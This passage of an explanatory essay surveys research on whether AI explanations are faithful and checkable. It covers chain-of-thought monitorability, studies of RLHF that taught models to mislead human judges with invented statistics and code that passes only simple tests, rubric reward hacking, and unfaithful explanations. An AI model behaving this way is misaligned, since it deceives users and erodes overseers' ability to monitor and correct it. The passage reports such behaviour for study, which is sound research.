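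Every line after the first follows from the ones before it, so a checker who accepted the cosine value would find nothing wrong. A calculator would expose the error without anyone looking inside the network. Tracing also explains why the model produced that false number, which would help a developer prevent it from happening again.

Tracing comes closest to observing the basing relation directly, but it is laborious and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those accounts covered only part of the computation. The substitute network used for tracing can also differ from the original. Proving that such an account is complete would require something like the formal explanations of networks that the Alignment Research Center is looking for.

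### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. They argue that hint tests will become uninformative as models improve, because the tests can't measure faithfulness in a model that ignores the hint. Recent models do follow wrong hints less often, which supports this concern, but they still follow some hints, so the tests remain somewhat useful.

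The test has these steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a similar question. The second patient might differ only in age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the second question.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again after reading the explanation.
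5. The first model answers the second question, and the tester scores both predictions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the rise is 6 of the 20 points still available, so the score is 30%. The same 6-point rise from 60% would score only 15%, because 40 points were available.

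The second question has to be close to the first. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. An observer predicting the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would have to guess what weight the model would give for the bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real records that differed in at most two details, along with variations on a moral dilemma. Most of the records were about patients, employees and bank customers.

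They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations to users.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those written for the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The evidence shows that the explanations contain information specific to the model, but the model may not have gotten it by observing its own computation. A model that habitually treats cholesterol as important when diagnosing will also tend to cite it when it considers the case again to write an explanation, even if it has no record of what it did the first time. Which account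 is right makes little difference for predicting the model's next diagnosis.

The explanations still produced less than half of the possible improvement. Between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and about 7% for leading ones. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The comparison resembles the Supreme Court's in *Miller-El*, where a stated principle was also not applied to a similar case that differed in a sensitive respect.

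Mayne and colleagues think the models give misleading explanations mainly because they have trouble describing how they use the most relevant details. Most of the misleading explanations don't look like attempts to hide a bias. When a model had to predict a person's income, changing the person's education made a misleading explanation roughly 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference.

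A related test has the model produce the altered question itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models tried to edit an input so that their own answer would change. If a model says a patient has heart disease, and changing only the type of chest pain reverses the diagnosis, then the chest pain made a difference. The edit has to be small, since replacing the whole description would probably reverse the answer too. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success.

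Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend. Explanations improved with model size in one family of openly available models and tended to improve in another, but they did not improve with size among the commercial models. The tests may measure different abilities, since finding a small edit that reverses an answer takes skill as well as an accurate account of the first answer.

### Training models to explain themselves

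If prediction can measure faithfulness, a developer can also use it as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a model answer each question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model read the reasoning given with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without it. Training reinforced reasoning that led to a correct prediction and discouraged the rest. When the prediction was wrong, the first model also tried to rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and it trained on the successful rewrites.

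The reward penalised the model only when it followed the professor without showing it, which cleanly separates faithful reasons from good ones. A model that writes "I chose B because a professor favours it" has given a faithful reason, and the reader can decide whether it's a good one.

Hase and Potts measured the share of influenced answers that a reader of the reasoning correctly identified as influenced, and the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly identified as uninfluenced. They multiplied the two shares and took the square root to get a score. A reader who correctly identifies 90% of influenced answers and 80% of uninfluenced ones scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 85%, while one who labels every answer influenced scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points.

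The training raised the accuracy of predictions by only about 2 points on more general altered questions, such as the same question about a different mixture or with "most" changed to "least". The improvement also didn't extend to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. The model had apparently learned to report some kinds of influence, which is useful where those kinds are the main concern, but not to describe its reasoning in general. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

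Other methods train the answer to depend more on the written steps, as one of Yu and colleagues' rewards also aimed to do. Hase and Potts include work by Anwar and colleagues (2025) among these methods. Such training doesn't address omissions, because an answer can depend on every written step even when the model fails to mention a hint that influenced which steps it wrote.

### How much the reasoning reveals

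Researchers want faithful reasoning so they can notice when an AI system is about to do something harmful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described readable reasoning as an opportunity that might not last. They recommended monitoring it alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

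A model's written reasoning can show how it reached its answer partly because models have needed to write down intermediate steps. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can complete a long enough calculation only by relying on intermediate results it has already written. If the model can do the whole calculation without writing anything down, the text may still describe that calculation, but it doesn't have to.

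Models can now do much more without written working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured this using mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those that would take the student about 6 minutes.

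OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes of the change by measuring how well models reason without writing and how much they can control their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text before further training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to network design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

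AISI reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight "ever more critical" because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

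These mostly measure what models can do, and OpenAI describes its two measures as imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing may still write out its real reasoning when it has room to. But a checker can no longer assume that a hard problem forced the model to show its work, so finding no suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### What a sound but unfaithful justification is good for

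If a model finds a theorem without writing anything and then produces a proof that Lean accepts, the theorem is as well supported as if the model had discovered it through the proof. The same is true of human discoveries. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene reacts and what X-rays show, and the dream isn't evidence for or against it.

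A sound argument can also give its reader a doxastically justified belief, meaning one held for good reasons, even if the model lacks one. Someone who follows the schoolbook addition of 36 and 59 believes that the sum is 95 because of that addition, however the network produced its answer.

An unfaithful justification is less useful when its reasons are fallible, because the strength of the evidence then depends on how the model chose them. Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a useless drug, and each trial had a 10% chance of looking favourable by luck. If a model picks two trials at random and reports them, there is a 1% chance that both are favourable. If it decides in advance that the drug works and searches for support, it has about a 61% chance of finding at least two favourable trials. The reader sees the same two real trials either way, but in the second case they are almost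 no evidence that the drug works. A complete proof doesn't have this weakness, because nothing the model left out could make the theorem false.

A reader who doesn't know how a model selected its evidence can still search for any trials it left out. This helps the reader judge the drug correctly, but it doesn't show how the model will answer a question about another drug. Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, then writes down the correct division to satisfy the teacher. A classmate who learns from that division will reduce 12/24 correctly, but the pupil may still strike out the 2s and get 1/4.

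## Measuring whether reasons help readers spot wrong answers

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For example, if a haulier asks an AI system whether a lorry can cross a bridge, the system's reasons are useful if they help the haulier check the answer. Fok and Weld call an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its answer, "largely irrelevant" to that decision, though it may still help a developer find faults in the model.

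Their example is a maze. If an AI only says that a route to the exit exists, the reader has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the reader can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A bad route doesn't show that the maze has no good one, however. Many other explanations don't let the reader check the answer. A program that labels a product review as fake may highlight the words that influenced it most, but those words don't show whether the review is fake.

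Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies of whether people working with an AI did better than either did alone. They did in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They also did in three of the other 24, but in those three people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the remaining 21, they did not do better. Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons themselves and proposed their theory to explain these results, so the list doesn't test the theory independently.

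### A score for justifications

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a way to measure the effect. They call a justification's power to help a reader judge the answer its error verifiability, and they score it as follows:

1. A reader sees a question and a model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right.
2. A reader sees the same question and answer with the justification, and judges again.
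3. The tester sorts the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgement in step 1 was correct.
4. The tester finds the share of correct judgements from step 2 in each group and averages the four shares.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The table compares two readers who make the same judgements in step 1. After they see a justification, one accepts every answer and the other reads more carefully.

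| Group | Answers | Correct judgements, accepts everything | Correct judgements, careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted at first | 40 | 0% | 50% |
| Wrong answer, rejected at first | 60 | 0% | 90% |
| Right answer, rejected at first | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Right answer, accepted at first | 700 | 100% | 95% |
| All answers together | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Average of the four groups | | 0.50 | 0.79 |

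Both readers are right about 90% of the time, but one accepts every answer and so never catches an error. The score reveals this difference because the 40 wrong answers that fooled the readers at first carry as much total weight as the 700 easy right ones.

A reader who ignores the justification and repeats the first judgement also scores 0.5, because two groups score 0% and the other two score 100%. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped. If two different readers make the judgements, and each is right 80% of the time whatever they see, every group scores 80% even if the justification is blank. The score is therefore most informative for comparing two justifications for the same answers.

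### Students and model judges

To find out whether models could stand in for human readers, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test. The students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with a justification. Three small models judged all 40 with and without justifications.

| Judge | Accuracy from the answer alone | Accuracy with the justification |
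|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.836 | 0.809 |
| Models, judging at once | 0.550 | 0.848 |
| Models, after written reasoning | 0.850 | 0.908 |

The students' figures correspond to 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They show that the justifications didn't help these students much. This isn't surprising, because most of the students could evidently check the answers themselves, and reasons matter more to readers who can't.

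Part of the models' large improvement arises because Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 problems so that quick model judgements from the answer alone would be right on only half of them. Models that first wrote out their own reasoning are a fairer comparison. They reached 0.850 without a justification, so reading someone else's working helped about as much as doing some of their own.

Models replaced people in the rest of the study. They wrote out their reasoning before judging when they saw only the answer, but judged immediately when they saw the justification, because these settings best matched the students' judgements. Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models are therefore a rough substitute for students, and they have not been tested as a substitute for other people.

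### More right answers, but errors no easier to see

Zhu and colleagues then followed two small open models through their training. The table gives results for one of them, Tulu 3.1-8B, on school maths problems. The last column is the share of hard-to-spot errors that the judges caught. An error counts as hard to spot if it fooled the judges before they saw the justification.

| Stage of training | Answers right | Score | Hard-to-spot errors caught |
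|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Trained on example answers | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Final release | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 |

The score rose when the model learned from examples, then stopped rising while accuracy climbed by another 22 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every reply more fluent, so the reasons given for wrong answers read as well as those given for right ones, and readers can no longer use clumsy passages to spot errors.

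Another explanation is that the wrong answers changed. The model got 34% of the problems wrong before preference training and 18% afterwards, and the remaining errors were probably on harder problems, where a judge would miss more of them regardless of how the model wrote. The measurements are also noisy. In separate comparisons in the same paper, the last-column figure for the final release is 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424, a spread larger than the drop from 0.717 to 0.602.

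Similar doubts apply to a comparison of seven models, in which the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right but scored only 0.567. It got about three of the 200 problems wrong, and those few determine half of its score. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the pattern, getting 90.3% of the same problems right and scoring the highest of the seven, at 0.833. It is safer to conclude that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee verifiability, so a developer who wants both has to measure both. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026.

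### New wording and new information

If fluent wording hides errors, different wording might reveal them. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications in numbered steps, in formal prose or in fewer words, always keeping the same answer. They also tried two methods that add information:

- **Comparison with other attempts.** The rewriting model reads several other answers to the same question, notes where they disagree with the original, and marks the doubtful steps.
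- **Fact-checking.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version carries a visible note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify.

The table gives the range of changes in the score across three small models.

| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Academic knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording only | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
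| Comparison with other attempts | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Fact-checking | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Rewording made errors in school maths harder to see for every model and style. A rewrite that keeps the content doesn't show which step is wrong, and it may hide where the reasoning went wrong. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that highlighting parts of a model's reasoning can help people recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones persuasive.

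Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same question worked in mathematics, where a disagreement points to a mistake, but did little for factual questions, where the attempts can all make the same mistake. Fact-checking helped modestly with factual questions, but it in effect gave the reader a stronger model's opinion of the answer. The gain depends on having a checker that already knows more than the model being checked.

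Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler way to warn readers about wrong answers. They ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. In most cases, hedging every answer or none worked at least as well, and the gain from selective hedging was usually below 0.02. Selective hedging can warn readers only if a model's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong, which was often not the case for these models.

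### People who rely on explanations

Other experiments have asked larger groups of people to judge explanations, with mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

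| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing people an argument for the answer made them more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning looks better in their own figures, since it raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments on both sides could be due to chance.

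People's ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. They most often called the one-sided argument helpful (83% of the time), though another model had written it afterwards to defend the answer. People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer correctly (56% compared with 67%). *Trust Me on This* (2026) likewise found that people's trust in a reply didn't always match its quality.

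Explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested people on logic questions from the American law school admission test, chosen so that the AI was right on 60%. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw its explanation were right 72.5% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the explanation raised the share who found the right answer from 27.5% to 47.5%, so more than half of the AI's errors still went uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people.

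The result was different for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing its explanation made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

Fok and Weld's theory could explain the contrast, since a reader can compare an explanation of a logic question with the passage line by line. But they had classed written explanations of logical reasoning questions as not allowing verification. Without a way to tell in advance which explanations readers can use to check an answer, researchers applying the theory may call an explanation verifiable just because it helped.

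Persuasiveness alone doesn't seem to be enough to help readers spot wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate on average. Links to sources can reduce misplaced reliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), although few people inspect the evidence behind them.

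### Training on people's approval

In these experiments, the explanations were fixed before anyone judged them. Developers also use people's judgements to train models, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect judgements of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches a model to be right or to seem right. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. To make the comparison fair, they counted false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

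| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Story, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general preferences between replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. The story model learned to support wrong choices with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests that people tended to try. In one example, its program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

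Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the stories. When they repeated one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its rewards rose.

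They didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two experiments, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. But their objection changes what the original result is evidence for. A reward model that can't see the story can't tell whether an answer is correct, so it can only reward persuasiveness. When the reward model could see the story, correct answers earned higher rewards. The incentive to mislead therefore depends on how well the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, and full information doesn't always remove it. A maths problem contains everything needed to judge a solution, yet in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment on debate training, the model trained without a critic still learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

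### Why selection weakens approval

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how a checker that is useful at first can fail under optimization pressure. A model can write three replies: a good one with a true quality of 0.9, a mediocre one with 0.6 and a bad one with 0.4. The checker gives them rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The bad reply gets the highest reward because it has a showy feature that the checker favors. The model writes the good and mediocre replies 49% of the time each and the bad one 2%.

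Now suppose a developer has the model write several drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Drafts | Chance of keeping the bad reply | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few drafts improves quality because the checker usually prefers a good reply to a mediocre one. With more drafts, the rare bad reply that the checker scores highest nearly always appears and is selected. The reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward would see what looks like steady progress. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same kind of selection to study models that endorse a user's false belief, and measures selection pressure by the number of drafts.

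When a model's training leads an equally careful reader to accept more wrong answers, the reader's approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and a reader accepts 80% of the right ones. If the reader also accepts 41% of the wrong ones, as in Wen and colleagues' first comparison, approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 66%. If training raises false acceptances to 65% and changes nothing else, approval raises the chance only to 55%.

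This matters most when a checker is trusted for its track record rather than a definition of a good justification. Once a developer uses the checker for selection or training, that record goes out of date, and someone has to measure the checker's errors again on the new arguments.

### Whether written criteria hold up better

A developer could instead reward a model for meeting a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions, then had three leading models check the results.

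Some of the failures came from the model that graded replies against the rubric during training. If a criterion requires two side effects and the reply includes only one, a lenient grader may give credit anyway. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

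A stronger grader didn't solve the other problem, which was in the rubrics. On the medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the reply from the model trained with the stronger grader 85.8% of the time, but judges of the same kind without a rubric preferred the original model's reply 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

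Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% penalised errors and other faults. Someone writing a rubric can list what a good reply should mention, but not every way a reply might mislead. The model could therefore gain points by adding more claims, even if some were false. The judges without a rubric were also models and may share blind spots. The study shows that these changes occurred together, but doesn't prove that the imbalance caused them.

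Written criteria still have the advantage that people can find and fix their gaps. For example, a developer who finds that a rubric ignores false claims can add a penalty for them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and repairing defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never trains twice on the same list. It also tracks how many criteria the training grader credits but a stronger model rejects.

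How heavily we can select replies by a criterion depends on whether a reply can meet its wording without having the quality it is meant to measure. A medical reply can mention everything on a checklist and still be wrong. Unless Lean's kernel has a fault, a proof it accepts establishes the proof's formal statement, even if a model produced it after a million failed attempts. But selecting for accepted proofs favours those that exploit faults in the kernel or mistakes in the formal statement.

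## Judging reasons when there is no answer key

For some questions, nobody will ever have a correct answer to check against. No experiment can show whether a state may move families out of their homes to end segregation. Other questions have answers that come too late to help. Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until then, and a laboratory that picks a research direction this month may not learn for years whether it chose well. In both cases, a checker who has to decide now can only judge the reasons.

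Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by debating arguments. They think people can grade such arguments more easily than conclusions. For example, some critics object that utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most total welfare, fails when amounts of welfare are infinite. If a defender has limited the theory to finite cases, utilitarians and their critics can agree that the objection is nearly irrelevant.

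### Recognising philosophical progress

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, described a deeper difficulty in the 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which is about what philosophy is and how it works. Dai argued that people seem to make progress in philosophy, and to recognise it, without being able to say what that progress is. Unlike a mathematical dispute, which a proof can end, a philosophical dispute always leaves room for another counterargument, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle it.

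Dai compared philosophy to a computer program that can revise its answer any number of times. The program may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. A developer could train a model to imitate the program's past behaviour, but without knowing how the program works, the developer couldn't tell whether the model would end up with the same answer as the program.

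Dai divided philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and revising how people do both in light of past arguments. A model might learn to evaluate arguments from examples of people doing so. Proposing ideas is harder to learn because there are few examples of important new ones, and revising how people think is harder because the changes aren't visible. A model trained in 1750 to match respectable European opinion on slavery would probably have learned to accept it, and its developers would have counted that as success.

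In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The interview also covers extremely persuasive AI, which could distort people's sense of progress.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objects that metaphilosophy is so broad a concept that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it. That is a reasonable complaint about it as a research project, but the worry about AI remains. There may also be no correct method to find, only habits of argument that people happen to have. People would then have to decide which habits they endorse, and that is a reason to decide before handing the work to AI. A particularist could reply to Dai that clear cases are enough without a definition, but philosophy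 has fewer clear cases than arithmetic.

### Research that is hard to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a similar problem in research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he is most optimistic about having AI do research that people can check with experiments, formal methods such as proofs, or both. He calls the rest conceptual. For example, researchers can test whether a lie detector for AI models catches lies they planted, but they have to rely partly on argument to judge whether it would still work on a far more capable model that knew about it. Carlsmith proposes doing a great deal of the checkable research first and using the results to automate the conceptual research safely.

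In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agrees that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it. He adds that experiments can often test the claims this thinking produces. But someone must still interpret the experiments and notice, for instance, that one measurement is closer than another to what researchers care about.

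*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) treats that interpretation as a serious obstacle. It describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. One such task is working out what a safety test measures. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant the results are. On this account, even Carlsmith's checkable research ends in a judgement that nobody can check directly.

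A summary from UK AISI explains why errors may be harder to catch when AI does the research. Training favours mistakes that reviewers miss, the mistakes may not resemble human ones, people may be unable to evaluate some arguments, and models that share training data may make the same errors. If ten safety tests all missed the same dangerous behaviour for the same reason, a report that treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if it described every result correctly.

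### Written rubrics

A written rubric can substitute for an answer key. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically harmful to a reply) to +3 (critically important). A second expert then reviewed each rubric.

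Two experts independently graded the same replies, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model chosen to replace them scored at least 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts for every group of replies it graded.

A good rubric for a contested question should not favour one conclusion. To test this, experts wrote strong essays of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. Essays for one set of conclusions scored 0.53 on average and essays for the other scored 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. The rubrics also gave significantly different scores to essays that experts wrote to be low, medium or high quality.

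Even the strong essays fell well short of the top score of 1. Rubrics tend to favour long replies because a short essay can't easily cover 20 or more points. *MOREBENCH* also reports a score corrected for length. About 39% of the criteria reward a reply for identifying a moral consideration or an underlying assumption, and fewer than 10% penalise anything. A model can list considerations without working out how they bear on one another.

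Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a grader had wrongly credited a reply during training on medical and science questions:

- In 36% of them, the reply met only part of the criterion.
- In 35%, the grader credited something the reply had left unstated.
- In 29%, the reply contained something related to the criterion but different from it.

A weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so using a stronger grader reduces the errors without changing their kind. A criterion such as "explains how autonomy and equality should be balanced" can lead to all three kinds of error, since a reply can mention both values and say that a balance is needed without explaining how to strike it.

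Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign of lenient grading that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write replies with the rubric, then measured how likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. In all four training runs, this likelihood peaked close to the point where stricter graders' scores peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. The sign wouldn't reveal that the rubric had left out an important consideration.

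### Experts as a stand-in for the truth

A developer can instead ask experts to judge the argument as a whole. Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality measures how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how well the critique refutes those claims. The product of the two is the share of the position that the critique refutes. The experts then gave an overall rating by adjusting that product for qualities such as clarity and insight.

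To see how far experts agree, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They spent seven to eight hours discussing the ratings and were told to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself.

| Ratings | Average difference from the experts' final average |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
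| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. Raters with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was right could still largely agree on how strong the critique was. This supports grading arguments instead of conclusions, although a small group with similar interests may agree more than philosophers in general would. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, so a model trained on the collection learns mostly from her judgement.

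Agreement with experts also can't show that a model has become better than they are. Epoch AI reports scores on an expanded version of the collection. Each score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the benchmark's creators estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85. A model that noticed a flaw the experts had missed would lose marks for it, as Heawood would have in 1890 if mathematicians who accepted Kempe's proof had graded his objection.

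Developers could also train on such ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples) can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and it suggests using the method to build reward models. Another model trained with such a reward model could then learn to exploit the experts' mistakes.

### One question graded twice

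One text in Cooper and colleagues' collection argues that every district should match the country's ethnic proportions. If housing quotas fail, the state should relocate households and compensate them. The reason given is that where people live controls their access to schools, transport and credit. Suppose an AI has to argue against this proposal and writes two replies:

- **Reply A** says that people have a right to choose where they live, that moving would cut them off from friends and jobs, that segregation does real harm, and that housing vouchers might help. It concludes that, on balance, the state should not relocate anyone.
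- **Reply B** accepts that segregation cuts people off from services. It argues that the state could fund schools and transport equally and stop lenders from using addresses. The reason given for relocation would then no longer apply, so the state should not relocate anyone.

The table grades both replies with an invented rubric and then with ratings that an expert might give.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
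|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the right to choose where to live | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why one consideration outweighs another | +3 | Not met | Not met |
| Acknowledges the harm of segregation | +2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the cost to people who have to move | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Offers a less coercive alternative | +2 | Met | Met |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | +1 | Met | Met |
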